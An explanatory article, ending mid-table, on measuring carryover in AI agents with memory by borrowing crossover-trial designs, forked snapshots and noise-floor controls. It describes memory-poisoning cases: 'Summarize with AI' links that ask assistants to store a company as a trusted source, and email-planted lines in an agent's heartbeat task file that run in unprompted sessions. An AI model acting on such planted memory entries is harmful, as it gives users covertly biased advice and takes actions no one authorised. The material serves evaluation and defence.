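# Designing evaluations that detect persistent carryover in AI agents with memory

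## Carryover, crossover trials and agents with memory

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a mailbox or a code editor. The model works from its context window, the text it can process at once, which is empty when a new conversation starts. Developers therefore give agents a memory, a store that persists after a conversation ends and from which software copies text into later conversations. Here, a session means one task or conversation that starts with a context window that is empty except for text copied from memory.

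Memory lets an input from one session affect an agent's behaviour in a later session, perhaps weeks afterwards. This effect is called carryover, a term from clinical trials, where it describes a treatment effect that continues after the scheduled treatment period. Carryover is a particular concern in crossover trials, in which each patient takes several treatments in a randomised order. These trials try to keep carryover from distorting comparisons between treatments, but evaluators can use the same designs to measure carryover in agents.

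### One fact on its way through memory

Suppose a traveller tells an assistant that she is in Singapore and needs somewhere to eat tonight. That remark can affect the assistant's answers next month only if software records it, keeps it and retrieves it, and the model acts on it.

Products differ in when they save to memory and how much they save. ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, saved memories only during the conversation and relied on strong cues such as a request to remember, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a product announcement of June 2026. Claude Code, a coding agent, writes notes for itself as it works, but not in every session. It saves a note only if the information looks useful for a future conversation, according to Anthropic's documentation. An agent may therefore save nothing from the remark about Singapore.

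The trace, if there is one, may be a line in a text file or an entry in a vector database, where software turns each sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Or a background process may add it to a running summary of the user, along with material from dozens of other chats.

Whether the trace affects a given session then depends on retrieval. At the start of every conversation, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its memory index, whichever is less. It opens the more detailed topic files only on demand. A note on line 250 stays on disk but does not reach the model at startup. With a vector database, software instead compares the new request with the stored entries and returns the closest matches.

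Whatever the agent retrieves from memory goes into the context window with the user's request, and the model responds to both. In OpenAI's example of how this goes wrong, a traveller who has long since flown home from Singapore asks for take-out that is still open tonight and gets a list of places in Singapore, where it is about 5:19 on Sunday morning.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for attacks through agent memory, put the cycle into two equations:

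Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)  and  cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Mₜ is the state of memory after session t, and τₜ is the full record of that session. U covers everything the memory system does when it writes, including extracting, merging and rewriting. At the start of session t, the retrieval procedure ρ takes the request xₜ and the memory Mₜ₋₁ and returns the text cₜ that the model receives. An input from session 3 can therefore reach session 9 through memory only if its content survives every write from M₃ to M₈ and ρ then selects it for x₉.

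The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) splits the writing step in two. Formation selects what to keep from a session, and evolution then merges entries, resolves conflicts between them or discards some. Evolution deserves separate attention in carryover evaluations because it can change a stored fact without any new input on the subject. For example, ChatGPT's current background process, which OpenAI calls dreaming, rewrites "You're going to Singapore in July" as "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over.

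### Where an earlier input can persist

Hu and colleagues distinguish three forms of agent memory. Token-level memory consists of discrete units such as text, parametric memory is stored in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and latent memory is stored in the model's internal numerical states. Notes, databases and summaries are all token-level, but even token-level memory varies widely. The five memory systems in *MemoryDojo* use linked notes, a graph of entities and relations, a hierarchy of memory tiers, extracted facts, and linked records of facts and episodes.

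One remark can also be stored in several places at once. ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it.

Scheduled tasks are a less obvious store. Some agents have a heartbeat, a timer that wakes the agent at fixed intervals. *After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up in which the interval is 30 minutes by default. Each time the agent wakes, a fixed prompt directs it to open a task file and carry out whatever is listed there. The agent can also edit this file. If an email in Monday's inbox gets it to add a line, the agent can act on that line on Monday night, in a session that no user started.

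Carryover can also come from the agent's environment. A sent message stays in the mailbox and a changed file stays in the project folder, whatever happens to the agent's own notes. Claude Code reads a project's instruction file at the start of each session, and teams share that file through version control, so a colleague's agent can read a line that another person's agent added.

The weights are the hardest store to inspect. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal ChatGPT accounts to improve its models, unless the account holder turns that setting off. Any resulting influence is stored in the weights, not as a sentence that someone could find and delete. *Learning to Remember (2026)*, another survey, also counts deliberate weight edits and adapters (small sets of extra weights that developers train on top of a model) as memory.

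Carryover can affect an agent's performance even without an attacker. *MemBodied (2026)* describes a robot-control model with an associative memory that its developers reset at the start of every training episode. When they let the memory persist across episodes in an exploratory test, mean success over five manipulation tasks fell from 50.0% to 36.8%. Success fell on four tasks but rose from 22% to 28% on the fifth, which involves ranking blocks by trial and error. The developers do not claim that the old information helped on that task, but the mixed results are a reason not to assume that carryover always affects performance in the same direction.

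An agent with no memory store, or with one that never changes, has no carryover, but its results can look as if it does. *Learning on the Job (2026)* includes a baseline without memory that passed 6.4% of its trials on average. Yet when it passed a task once, it passed the same task on the next trial 61% of the time (with a wide interval, 25% to 83%, because it solved only 13 of 97 tasks). This happened without any information carrying over between trials, because a few tasks were easy for the baseline and most were not. Seeing an agent behave the same way twice is therefore poor evidence that the first occasion caused the second. A controlled comparison addresses this problem.

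### How a crossover trial works

In a parallel trial, one group of patients takes drug A and another takes drug B, and differences between patients make the comparison less precise. In a crossover trial, every patient takes both drugs. A randomly chosen half take A and then B, and the rest take B and then A. Each patient acts as their own control, so the trial usually needs fewer patients for the same precision.

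The standard vocabulary appears in *CONSORT 2010 statement* (Dwan, Li and colleagues, 2019), which extends a widely used checklist for reporting trials to the crossover design. A period is the time in which a patient receives one treatment. A sequence is the order of treatments, AB or BA. A washout is a treatment-free gap between periods, long enough for the first drug to wear off. A period effect is a change in the outcome over time that treatment did not cause, as when hay fever eases because the season ends. Carryover occurs when the effect of the first treatment persists into the second period.

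This example uses invented numbers to show how these interact. Untreated patients with chronic pain rate their pain 7 out of 10. Drug A lowers that score by 3 points and drug B lowers it by 1. In the second period, better weather lowers everyone's score by a further point, which is a period effect. The last column shows what happens if drug A's effect also persists and lowers the next period's score by 2 points.

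| Sequence | Period 1 | Period 2, after a full washout | Period 2, if A lingers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A then B | 4 (on A) | 5 (on B) | 3 (on B) |
| B then A | 6 (on B) | 3 (on A) | 3 (on A) |

With a full washout, patients in the AB sequence score 1 point lower on A than on B, and those in the BA sequence score 3 points lower. The average is 2 points, which is the true difference between the drugs. The period effect cancels out because it favors B in the AB sequence and A in the BA sequence. If A's effect persists while patients take B, the AB patients instead score 1 point higher on A than on B. A's estimated advantage then shrinks to 1 point, half its true value.

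Dwan and colleagues point out that carryover can come from a patient's reaction to the first treatment, such as a memory of its side effects, as well as from drug left in the body. They advise preventing it by design. One trial they cite used a two-week washout, equal to at least five half-lives of either drug, which leaves about 3% of the original amount in the body. They recommend against testing for carryover afterwards, because a two-sequence trial has too little power to detect it and cannot distinguish it from a drug working differently in the second period. Instead, they recommend that trialists assume carryover is negligible and justify that assumption.

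According to Penn State's *Lesson 15*, a course page on crossover designs, the design should also be used only for chronic, stable diseases and for treatments that relieve the disease without curing it. If A cures the patient in the first period, there is no disease left for B to treat in the second.

### Measuring what the trialist tries to remove

A trialist treats the 2 points that A took off the next period's score as contamination, but someone evaluating an agent wants to measure that kind of effect. The evaluator first gives the agent an exposure, the input whose later effect is being tested, such as a web page that praises one software vendor. In a later session, the evaluator gives the agent a probe, a task that is identical in all arms of the experiment, such as a request to compare vendors. The evaluation measures how far the exposure shifts the answer to the probe, so the evaluator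 cannot assume in advance that the shift is negligible.

Most of the vocabulary of crossover trials applies to agents with small changes. A period is one slot in the order of inputs, and a sequence is the whole order that one copy of the agent receives. Washout changes more, since it covers whatever happens between exposure and probe to remove the exposure's influence, such as waiting, unrelated tasks, deleting a memory entry or restoring an earlier saved state. Trialists want a washout long enough that they can ignore carryover, while agent evaluators often want to compare several washouts to find out which of them work. A permanent effect, such as a cure, would rule out a crossover trial in patients, but it is exactly what an evaluation of an agent should catch.

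An engineer can often copy an agent's state and later restore it exactly, which makes carryover much easier to study in agents than in patients, who cannot be returned to their condition before treatment. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, keeps its memory as plain text files on the user's disk and, according to its documentation, has "no hidden state" beyond them. An evaluator can save a snapshot, a copy of the agent's full state, and fork it, which means starting two or more runs from the same copy. One run gets the exposure and the other does not. A copy of OpenClaw's text files alone would miss part of the state, though, because its background consolidation keeps working data in a separate database. With a hosted product such as ChatGPT, an outside tester cannot take a snapshot and sees a memory summary that may omit details.

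The second difference, that a text file does not decay as a drug does, is harder to deal with. Pharmacologists can measure how quickly a drug leaves the body, so a trialist can use its half-life to decide how long to wait between treatments. Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period but leaves its memory files in place until the user or the agent edits or deletes them. When Xu and colleagues planted instructions in agents' memory and task files, they saw no steady decline in how often the instructions took effect over five later sessions. The files had not changed, so each session started from practically the same text.

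A remark's influence can also disappear and later return. When a user starts a fresh session, OpenClaw loads the daily notes from today and yesterday. Older notes reach the model only through search, unless the background process promotes their content to the long-term file, which loads every time. A remark could therefore affect Monday's and Tuesday's sessions, have no effect on Wednesday, and affect every session from the following week, once its content has been promoted. A tester who checked only on Wednesday would conclude that the influence had washed out.

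### "Summarize with AI" buttons

Businesses are already trying to produce carryover in other people's assistants. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported in *Manipulating AI memory for profit* that companies were placing buttons labelled "Summarize with AI" on their websites. Each button links to an AI assistant, and the link's address contains a prompt that the assistant loads when the user clicks. The prompt combines a request to summarize the page with a request to remember the company as a trusted source, or as the place to go for some topic in future conversations. If the assistant complies, it saves the second request to the user's memories.

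Microsoft's security researchers found 50 distinct prompts of this kind in links in email traffic over 60 days. The prompts came from 31 companies, in fields that included health, finance and legal services, and one of the companies sold security products. All were real businesses rather than criminal groups. Some prompts contained whole paragraphs of marketing copy to be stored in memory. The researchers traced the practice to free, ready-made tools whose makers advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

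Microsoft describes a hypothetical case in which a finance chief clicks such a button on a blog post. Weeks later, the assistant strongly recommends the blog's owner, a fictitious vendor, as a cloud provider, and the firm signs a contract worth millions. The 50 prompts are real attempts, but Microsoft does not say how many of them altered a later recommendation. It does report that their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier in its own Copilot.

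A real recommendation would not show that the click had an effect either, because the assistant might rank a sound, well-known vendor first even with an empty memory. Finding the click's effect requires knowing what the same assistant would have recommended without it.

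## The basic comparison: the same agent with and without the earlier input

In a hypothetical case, a travel assistant reads a document that praises a hotel chain, K. In a later session, the user asks it to pick a hotel, and it picks one of K's. The document may have caused that choice, or the assistant may have picked K anyway. To find out, an evaluator compares copies of the assistant that read the document with copies that read something else.

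### What exactly to estimate

Suppose the probe comes k sessions after the exposure. Carryover is the expected outcome of the probe after the exposure, minus its expected outcome after a neutral exposure, with the probe and everything else the same. A neutral exposure is a matched earlier input that lacks the content under test, the counterpart of a placebo. In symbols:

C(k) = E[Y(s, e, w, p)] − E[Y(s, n, w, p)]

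- Y is the outcome on the probe. In the hotel example it is 1 if the assistant picks K and 0 if it does not.
- s is the agent's full state just before the exposure, including its memory and files.
- e is the exposure and n is the neutral exposure.
- w is the series of inputs in the k − 1 sessions between exposure and probe. If the probe comes in the very next session, w is empty.
- p is the probe.
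- E is the average over starting states and over random variation in the agent's behaviour.

Statisticians call Y(s, e, w, p) a potential outcome because it stands for what would happen if the agent received e, whether or not the agent ever does.

The inputs w are the same in both terms, but the agent's behaviour in those sessions can differ. Suppose the assistant that read the praise recommends K in session 3 and saves a note about it, and the note influences its choice in session 5. That note is part of the document's effect, so the evaluator should leave it in place.

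*Principled analysis of crossover designs* (Jiang and Ding, 2025) gives the general form of this definition for trials with two treatments, A and B. Its k-th order carryover effect at period t compares the average outcomes under two treatment sequences that differ only at period t − k. *Panel Experiments and Dynamic Causal Effects* (2020) gives a broader version that compares any two treatment paths over the most recent periods.

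The carryover effect for a given k depends on the treatments in the other periods. Jiang and Ding count 2ᵗ⁻¹ such effects at period t, one for each combination of those treatments, which makes 16 for a probe in session 5. An assistant whose memory already holds complaints about K may react to the praise differently from one with an empty memory, so an estimate applies to the starting states and intervening sessions that the evaluator used. An average over a range of realistic snapshots is more useful than an average over many tests from one snapshot.

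In Jiang and Ding's framework, each trial subject has one fixed outcome for each sequence of treatments. But a language model can give different answers from exactly the same state, so E must average over that variation too.

### Forked pairs

A patient can start a trial on drug A or on drug B but not both, so a trialist sees only one of the two potential outcomes. With an agent, the evaluator can observe one run of each:

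1. Save a snapshot of the agent just before the exposure, and fork it into two branches.
2. Give the agent the exposure in one branch and the neutral exposure in the other.
3. End both sessions and wait until any background memory process has finished.
4. Run the same intervening sessions in both branches, if there are any.
5. Open a fresh session in each branch, give both the same probe and record the outcomes.
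6. Discard both branches and repeat from another snapshot.

Each pass produces one forked pair. In the hotel example, the neutral exposure is a guide of the same length and layout that describes several chains, K among them, and recommends none. The evaluator runs 200 pairs:

| | Picks K after the neutral guide | Picks another hotel after the neutral guide | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks K after the praise | 14 | 30 | 44 |
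| Picks another hotel after the praise | 6 | 150 | 156 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The assistant picks K in 44 of 200 runs (22%) after the praise and in 20 of 200 (10%) after the neutral guide, so carryover is 12 percentage points before any confidence interval or test. The 164 pairs in which both branches agree don't affect the difference. In the other 36, the assistant picks K only after the praise in 30 pairs and only after the neutral guide in 6, which gives the same result, (30 − 6)/200 = 12%.

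The assistant picked K in 22% of runs in the exposed branch and 10% of runs in the neutral branch, which contained no praise. An evaluator who had run only the exposed branch might have attributed every K pick to the document.

The two branches must not share anything that the agent can write to. Jiang and Ding assume that one subject's treatments do not affect another subject's outcomes, and a shared mailbox or project folder would break that assumption. If the exposed assistant emails the user about K and the neutral assistant later reads that email, both branches have received the praise, and the estimate of carryover shrinks.

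Step 6 matters because a probe is itself an input. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) used forks for this reason in *ContextEcho*, a study of long sessions with coding agents. They took snapshots at 12 positions along one session of 9,643 agent steps, asked each probe only on a fork, and then discarded the fork so that no probe could influence the answer to a later one. They forked the context of a single session, but the procedure applies directly to memory that lasts between sessions.

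An evaluator must also choose a probe that the exposure could plausibly affect. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026), which pairs stored memories with tasks, found that of the memories relevant to at least one task, 64% to 72% were relevant to only one. A request for a packing list would probably show no carryover from the hotel document, and the evaluator could not infer from that result whether the document affects hotel bookings.

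### What the second branch should receive

The simplest design would give the second branch no earlier input. The exposed assistant would then have been through an extra session, might have an extra memory entry, and would have recently dealt with hotels. Any of these differences could change its next choice, even if the praise had no effect.

Claude Code's memory index shows how this could happen. Only the start of the index loads, so a new entry near the top can push an old one past the limit. Suppose a travel assistant with a similar index reads a document praising K, loses the line "prefers family-run hotels" in this way, and then picks K more often. If the comparison branch received nothing, the praise would seem to have caused the whole change. If that branch instead received a neutral document that took up as much space in the index, such as one about train fares, it would lose the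 same line and the difference would disappear.

Even a neutral memory can change behaviour. *Layered Mutability* (2026), a study of agents that modify themselves, filled an agent's memory with 50 brief technical questions and answers, chosen not to push its behaviour in any direction. The agent's replies became shorter. The study attributes this to the terse style of the stored exchanges, combined with an instruction to avoid excessive caveats. One of its measures counted how many characters had changed between two replies, so a change in length alone could register as drift. The remedy is to match the format and length of the stored text across the branches, so that both are under the same influence on style.

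Evaluators can match context length by padding. In one set of runs in *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, every arm, including the one with no memory, receives unrelated filler up to the same total context length. The paper also discloses an easily repeated mistake in its software, which stored responses to save computation and could reuse one no-memory response for two comparisons with different padding. An evaluator who reuses neutral runs should check that each one matches the run it is compared with, including its padding.

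But filler controls only for length and structure. Ding and colleagues compared forks of a real coding session with forks of placeholder text that had the same length and turn structure. When they asked the model for its favourite programming language, it said it had no preference after the filler but chose Python after the real session. 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session on a 0-to-3 scale of how closely a reply kept to the usual assistant manner.

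Ding and colleagues also tried unrelated sessions and a shuffled version of the original, and both shifted the replies about as much as the original did. Almost any real agent work had this effect, not just that particular session, and a comparison with filler alone could not have shown that.

The choice of neutral exposure therefore decides which question the experiment answers. *Does Video Memory Use What It Retrieves?* (2026) makes this point about models that generate or interpret video with a memory of earlier frames. A single wrong memory can differ from the right one both in the specific object or place and in how well it fits the general context, so the study uses a series of replacements that remove more information at each step. For the hotel document, such a series might look like this:

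| Earlier input in the second branch | What the difference from the praise of K includes |
|---|---|
| Guide that describes K and other chains without recommending any | The endorsement of K |
| Guide to other chains that never mentions K | The endorsement and K's name |
| Article of equal length on an unrelated subject | The endorsement, K's name and the topic of hotels |
| Nothing | All of these, plus the effects of any extra session or memory entry |

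Each of these comparisons is valid, but they answer different questions. A regulator who wants to know what K gains from publishing the document may prefer the guide that never mentions K, because part of the gain may come from the name alone. Someone asking whether the assistant follows endorsements needs the guide that describes K neutrally. The evaluator should choose the comparison before seeing the results, because the four estimates could differ a lot.

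### The noise floor

Two branches can also have different outcomes when their inputs are identical. A replicate is a repeat of a run with nothing changed, and the noise floor is the rate at which outcomes differ between replicates.

Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A setting called temperature controls how random each choice of token is, and at temperature 0 the model should always take the most probable one. In practice, the way servers process requests in parallel causes small rounding differences, which can change the choice when two tokens are almost equally probable. Each token depends on the ones before it, so one different word can lead an agent to take a different series of actions.

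*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much repeated runs of the same agent differ, using 60,000 runs of coding agents on a standard set of 500 software tasks. Repeated runs usually diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and often ended in different solutions. Scores from single evaluations of the same agent varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the spread.

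When the overall score changes by a few points, the results of many more individual tasks may have changed. *WatchPoint* (2026) compared two evaluations of a coding agent that differed only after a failed first attempt, so the first attempts should have matched. Yet at temperature 0, the first attempt passed in one evaluation and failed in the other on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%). With another model, this happened on 104 of 820 tasks (12.7%).

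Results vary less between identical runs when the tasks are simpler. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave three models 150 tasks that only required writing the correct calls to software tools. Over ten identical runs, between 0.7% and 2.7% of the tasks changed result at least once. Published figures vary so widely that an evaluator cannot rely on a noise floor measured in someone else's experiment.

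In the same audit, Chen and colleagues made only trivial surface changes to the request, such as removing extra spaces or putting a neutral label around the text. The average accuracy of the Gemini model they tested stayed between 80% and 82%, but the tasks it passed varied with the wording. The spread they report implies that roughly 3% to 4% of its results changed between any two wordings.

A memory entry is text in the model's input, so adding almost any entry can change which hotel the agent picks. The agent may have been close to a tie between K and another hotel, in which case an extra line about train fares could change its choice. When one branch picks K and the other does not, that pair alone is weak evidence that the agent took the praise into account.

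For an agent with memory, each replicate should repeat the exposure session as well as the probe. *MemCode* (2026), which tests a memory system on questions about long conversations, ran its main experiment six times at temperature 0 and got between 77.9% and 78.7% of answers right. It lists memory writing, answering and scoring as sources of the variation. If an evaluator saves the agent's memory after the exposure and repeats only the probe, the measured noise floor won't include variation in what the agent writes to memory, or whether it writes anything.

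Testers often cannot control the temperature of a hosted model either. *AgentFairBench* (2026) estimated it from how often identical calls returned identical scores. The estimates for hosted models were between 0.5 and 0.9. The same method gave 0.01 for a model the testers ran themselves at 0, which suggests the estimates are sound.

Using another language model to score the answers adds further noise. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judge models reversed their own verdicts 2.8% and 7.9% of the time at temperature 0. The hotel example avoids this problem because a simple program can check which chain the assistant picked.

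Noise affects the two summaries of the hotel data differently. The branches disagreed in 36 of 200 pairs, or 18%. If the assistant had the same 10% chance of picking K after the neutral guide from every snapshot, two neutral runs would also disagree in 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 18% of pairs, even though neither run included the praise. If it always picked K from a tenth of the snapshots and never from the rest, two neutral runs would never disagree. The 10% rate is compatible with any noise floor from 0% to 18%, so the evaluator has to measure the floor by repeating the neutral run from each snapshot.

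The number of disagreements alone therefore cannot establish carryover in this example. The imbalance between 30 and 6 is much better evidence, because random disagreements between replicates are equally likely in either direction. On average, they cancel out of the 12-point difference, though they make it less precise.

### Small changes to a robot's memory

In *Beyond Success Rate*, Luo, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a protocol that separates the effect of a remembered fact from the effect of disturbing memory in any way. They ran simulated tests of vision-language-action systems, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements.

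In one task, Remember Color, a robot sees a cube of one colour. The cubes then disappear, and the robot has to choose the cube of the same colour from three or five. It makes two attempts, and its records from the first remain in memory during the second. Before the second attempt, Luo and colleagues changed the contents of those records but kept the labels that the system uses to search them, so the first search returned the same records as before. They then compared each result with an unaltered run from the same random seed:

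| Change to the stored records | Outcomes that changed, out of 388 |
|---|---|
| None (exact repeat) | 0 |
| Every stored number moved by the smallest step the format allows | 46 (11.9%) |
| Contents replaced from another run with the same target colour | 51 (13.1%) |
| Contents replaced from a run with a different target colour | 55 (14.2%) |

Exact repeats never changed the outcome, so the noise floor here was zero. A change too small to carry any meaning still altered almost one outcome in eight, and replacing the colour in memory altered only slightly more, 14.2%. If the experiment had compared only the unaltered run and the run with a different colour, readers might well have concluded that the robot was using the remembered colour.

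Luo and colleagues summarise each comparison with two numbers. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the reference run succeeds, c the number in which only the altered run succeeds, and n the number of pairs:

net benefit D = (b − c)/n  and  flip rate ρ = (b + c)/n

In the hotel data, with K as the outcome and the exposed branch as the reference, D is 12 percentage points and ρ is 18%. The gap between the two is wider for the robot. With three cubes, a different colour in memory changed 16.06% of outcomes but lowered success by only 3.63 points. Of 193 pairs, 19 changed from success to failure and 12 from failure to success. With five cubes, the flip rate was 12.31% and the net difference 2.05 points. The net difference can therefore be small even when many outcomes change.

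To isolate the effect of the fact itself, the protocol takes the flip rate for replacements with a different colour and subtracts the rate for replacements with the same colour. Averaged over the two versions of the task, the difference was 1.03 percentage points (90% interval −2.34 to 4.41), so there is no clear sign that the robot's outcomes depended on the colour in memory.

This result has three limitations. The three kinds of altered record all went through an installation routine that the exact repeats skipped, so some of the 11.9% may come from that routine rather than the tiny numerical change. The robot was also barely better than chance in ordinary runs, with 34.0% success on three cubes and 23.5% on five. Finally, the second attempt showed the coloured cube again, so the robot did not need to remember it. The experiment is good evidence that meaningless changes can flip outcomes,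 but it is a poor test of whether robots can use remembered facts.

Another task in the study did require memory. An earlier episode showed which drawer held an object, and the robot later had to choose between two closed drawers. The system chose correctly in all 202 trials with its records and in 53.0% without them. Luo and colleagues then altered the records for a scripted program that makes this choice. The tiny numerical change and a record with the same fact changed none of 401 decisions, while a record with a different fact changed all 401. This is what we would expect if behaviour depends on the fact alone, though a fixed script is a much easier case than a language model.

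The robot's movements in the drawer task were far less repeatable than the script's decisions. When Luo and colleagues replayed identical instructions, about 27% of outcomes changed. In one set of runs, editing a single byte of the instruction changed about 25% of outcomes. Without the replays, that edit would have seemed to have a large effect.

The protocol is easy to apply to the hotel assistant. The evaluator could run four versions of the exposure: an exact repeat, one with only the date changed, one with the praise for K reworded, and one that praises a rival chain, L, instead of K. If the assistant is responding to the praise, K's share should stay near 22% when the date or wording changes. Praise for L should return K's share to about 10% or lower and raise L's. If all the altered versions changed the choices to a similar extent, the evaluator should suspect that the assistant is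 sensitive to memory changes in general.

### Holding the question fixed

A weaker alternative to forks is to check whether a behaviour tends to follow itself in ordinary transcripts. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) did this within single conversations and then added a stricter check. The models it tested had all the earlier turns in the context window, so no memory store was involved, but the statistical problem is the same for agents with memory.

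One study had three open models answer 20-turn conversations made from existing questions, and recorded whether each reply contained a factual error, a refusal or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). On one set of harmful requests, the models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time after any other reply. This 57-percentage-point gap looks like strong carryover.

However, the conversations placed similar questions next to each other. A request that a model would refuse in any context tends to be next to another such request, so refusals would come in runs even if the model ignored the earlier turns. The memoryless baseline in *Learning on the Job* appeared consistent for much the same reason. When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions, the gap fell to 9 points. They take this as a sign that carryover depends on a coherent topic. But shuffling also separates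 the similar questions, so the drop could equally mean that much of the original gap came from the questions themselves.

Their stricter check holds the question fixed and varies what came before. They cut the pool from 5,000 questions to 200 so that questions would recur, and kept those that appeared at least once after the behaviour and at least once after its absence. They ran this test on one model, Llama 3.1. The gaps below are the difference in how often a behaviour occurs, depending on whether it had just occurred:

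| Behaviour and question set | Gap in ordinary conversations, three models | Gap with the question fixed, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 57 points | 17 points |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 59 points | 5 points |
| Sycophancy, user suggests the right answer | 33 points | 20 points |
| Sycophancy, user suggests a wrong answer | 14 points | 13 points |
| Factual errors, TriviaQA | 12 points | 3 points |
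| Factual errors, Natural Questions | 13 points | 3 points |

The gap stayed positive in all six sets, which supports the claim that earlier turns influence later ones. For refusals, though, it was far smaller than in the ordinary conversations. The columns cover different models and question pools, so the drop does not measure exactly how much the questions had contributed. But it is large enough to make carryover estimates from uncontrolled transcripts doubtful.

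Simhi and colleagues also counted how often Llama 3.1 gave both kinds of answer to a repeated question. This happened for 9% to 33% of repeated questions in the coherent conversations and for 8% to 25% in the shuffled ones. The model always chose its most probable token, so sampling is unlikely to explain most of these changes. Different earlier text was enough to change many answers, even when it was on a different topic from the question.

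Even with the question fixed, the comparison is not randomised, because nobody assigned the earlier refusal. It resulted from the questions before it, which also differed between the conversations. Simhi and colleagues therefore say that their work does not strictly demonstrate causality. A forked comparison would save the conversation just before the earlier turn, insert a refusal in one branch and a helpful reply to the same request in the other, and then put the same next question to both.

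## Choosing and randomising the order of inputs

A forked pair tests one exposure at a time. But agents normally read many documents, and an evaluator may want to know how these affect each other, or may have an agent that can't be forked. In both cases, the evaluator gives the agent several inputs in turn, and the sequences they choose determine which effects they can detect.

### Why AB and BA are not enough

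Suppose the hotel assistant reads one document in each of two sessions and picks a hotel at the end of each. Document A praises chain K, and document B is the neutral guide. Half the copies of the assistant read A and then B, and the rest read B and then A. The expected share of K picks is:

| Sequence | Period 1 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AB | m₁ + a | m₂ + b + λ(A) |
| BA | m₁ + b | m₂ + a + λ(B) |

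Here m₁ and m₂ are K's shares in periods 1 and 2 without either document. The documents' immediate effects, in the session when the assistant reads them, are a and b. Their residual effects in the next session are λ(A) and λ(B).

Subtracting the BA row's total from the AB row's total leaves only λ(A) − λ(B), the difference between the residual effects of the two inputs. This difference is called the differential carryover.

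The estimate therefore misses any carryover that A and B share. Suppose K's share starts at 10%, and A adds 20 points immediately while B adds none. Each document also adds 12 points in the next session, perhaps because both mention K. The AB copies then pick K in 30% of runs in the first session and 22% in the second, and the BA copies in 10% and 42%. The two shares add up to 52 for each order, so the estimate is zero despite 12 points of carryover from each document. We would see the same four numbers if neither document had a lasting effect and K had gained 12 points by cutting its prices before the second session.

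The subtraction also assumes that A's immediate advantage over B is the same in both periods. If it is d₁ in period 1 and d₂ in period 2, the difference between the totals is λ(A) − λ(B) + d₁ − d₂. Statisticians call a change from d₁ to d₂ a treatment-by-period interaction. The evaluator cannot separate this interaction from carryover using the four cell means, however many copies they run.

Guo and Deng (2015) ran into this problem at Microsoft, where they tested website changes by swapping users between the old and new versions after a week. In *Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment*, they point out that an experimenter with two groups can estimate either carryover or a week-to-week change in the treatment effect, but not both.

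### Balaam's design

Their solution is to add two groups that do not switch. The four sequences, AA, AB, BA and BB, form Balaam's design. The table below shows two invented explanations for the same AB and BA results. In one, A's praise adds 12 points in the next session. In the other, neither document has a lasting effect, but a price cut raises K's share after the neutral guide to 22%, and the praise then adds only 8 points.

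| Sequence | Period 1 | Period 2 if the praise has a lasting effect | Period 2 if K cuts its prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 30% | 42% | 30% |
| AB | 30% | 22% | 22% |
| BA | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| BB | 10% | 10% | 22% |

The two explanations give identical AB and BA rows but different AA and BB rows. AB and BB have the same second input and differ only in the first, so the difference between them in period 2 is carryover, which is 12 points under one explanation and 0 under the other. The same is true of AA and BA.

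These two comparisons need not agree. Penn State's *Higher-order Carryover Effects*, a course page, distinguishes simple carryover, which is the same whatever comes next, from complex carryover, which depends on the next treatment. If λ(A→B) is the residual effect of A in a session with input B, then:

AB − BB = λ(A→B) − λ(B→B)  and  AA − BA = λ(A→A) − λ(B→A)

The two comparisons could easily differ for an agent. When an agent reads the same praise a second time, its memory system may merge the new entry with the old one, so the first reading makes no difference. Guo and Deng's model includes carryover only for users who go from the new version back to the old one. An evaluator of an agent should report both comparisons before averaging them.

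Balaam's design still measures only differential carryover. If A and B each add 12 points in the next session, AB and BB both end at 22%. To detect a shared effect, the evaluator needs a third input that lacks the shared feature, such as the article on an unrelated subject.

With human subjects, the extra groups also make the estimate of the treatment effect less precise. If the two periods are equally variable and a person's results in them have a correlation of 0.5, then by Guo and Deng's formulas the estimate from a crossover has a third of the variance of the estimate from a parallel trial. The variance for the four-group design is between the two. Forking avoids much of this loss of precision, because all four sequences can start from the same snapshot. AB and BB then differ in their first document and in random variation, but not in the agent's history.

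Guo and Deng advise dropping the carryover term and refitting the model if the term is not statistically significant. This may suit a company testing whether a new feature works, but an evaluator of carryover would be removing the quantity they want to measure.

### Four inputs in four sequences

Four inputs can be ordered in 24 ways. An evaluator needs only four of these orders if each input follows every other input equally often. Let A be praise for K, B praise for its rival L, C the neutral guide and D the article on an unrelated subject.

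To build the sequences, write the letters around a circle in the order A, B, D, C. The first sequence starts at A, moves one step clockwise to B, then two steps to C, then three steps to D. To get each further sequence, replace every letter with the next one clockwise:

| Sequence | Which input directly follows which |
|---|---|
| A B C D | A→B, B→C, C→D |
| B D A C | B→D, D→A, A→C |
| D C B A | D→C, C→B, B→A |
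| C A D B | C→A, A→D, D→B |

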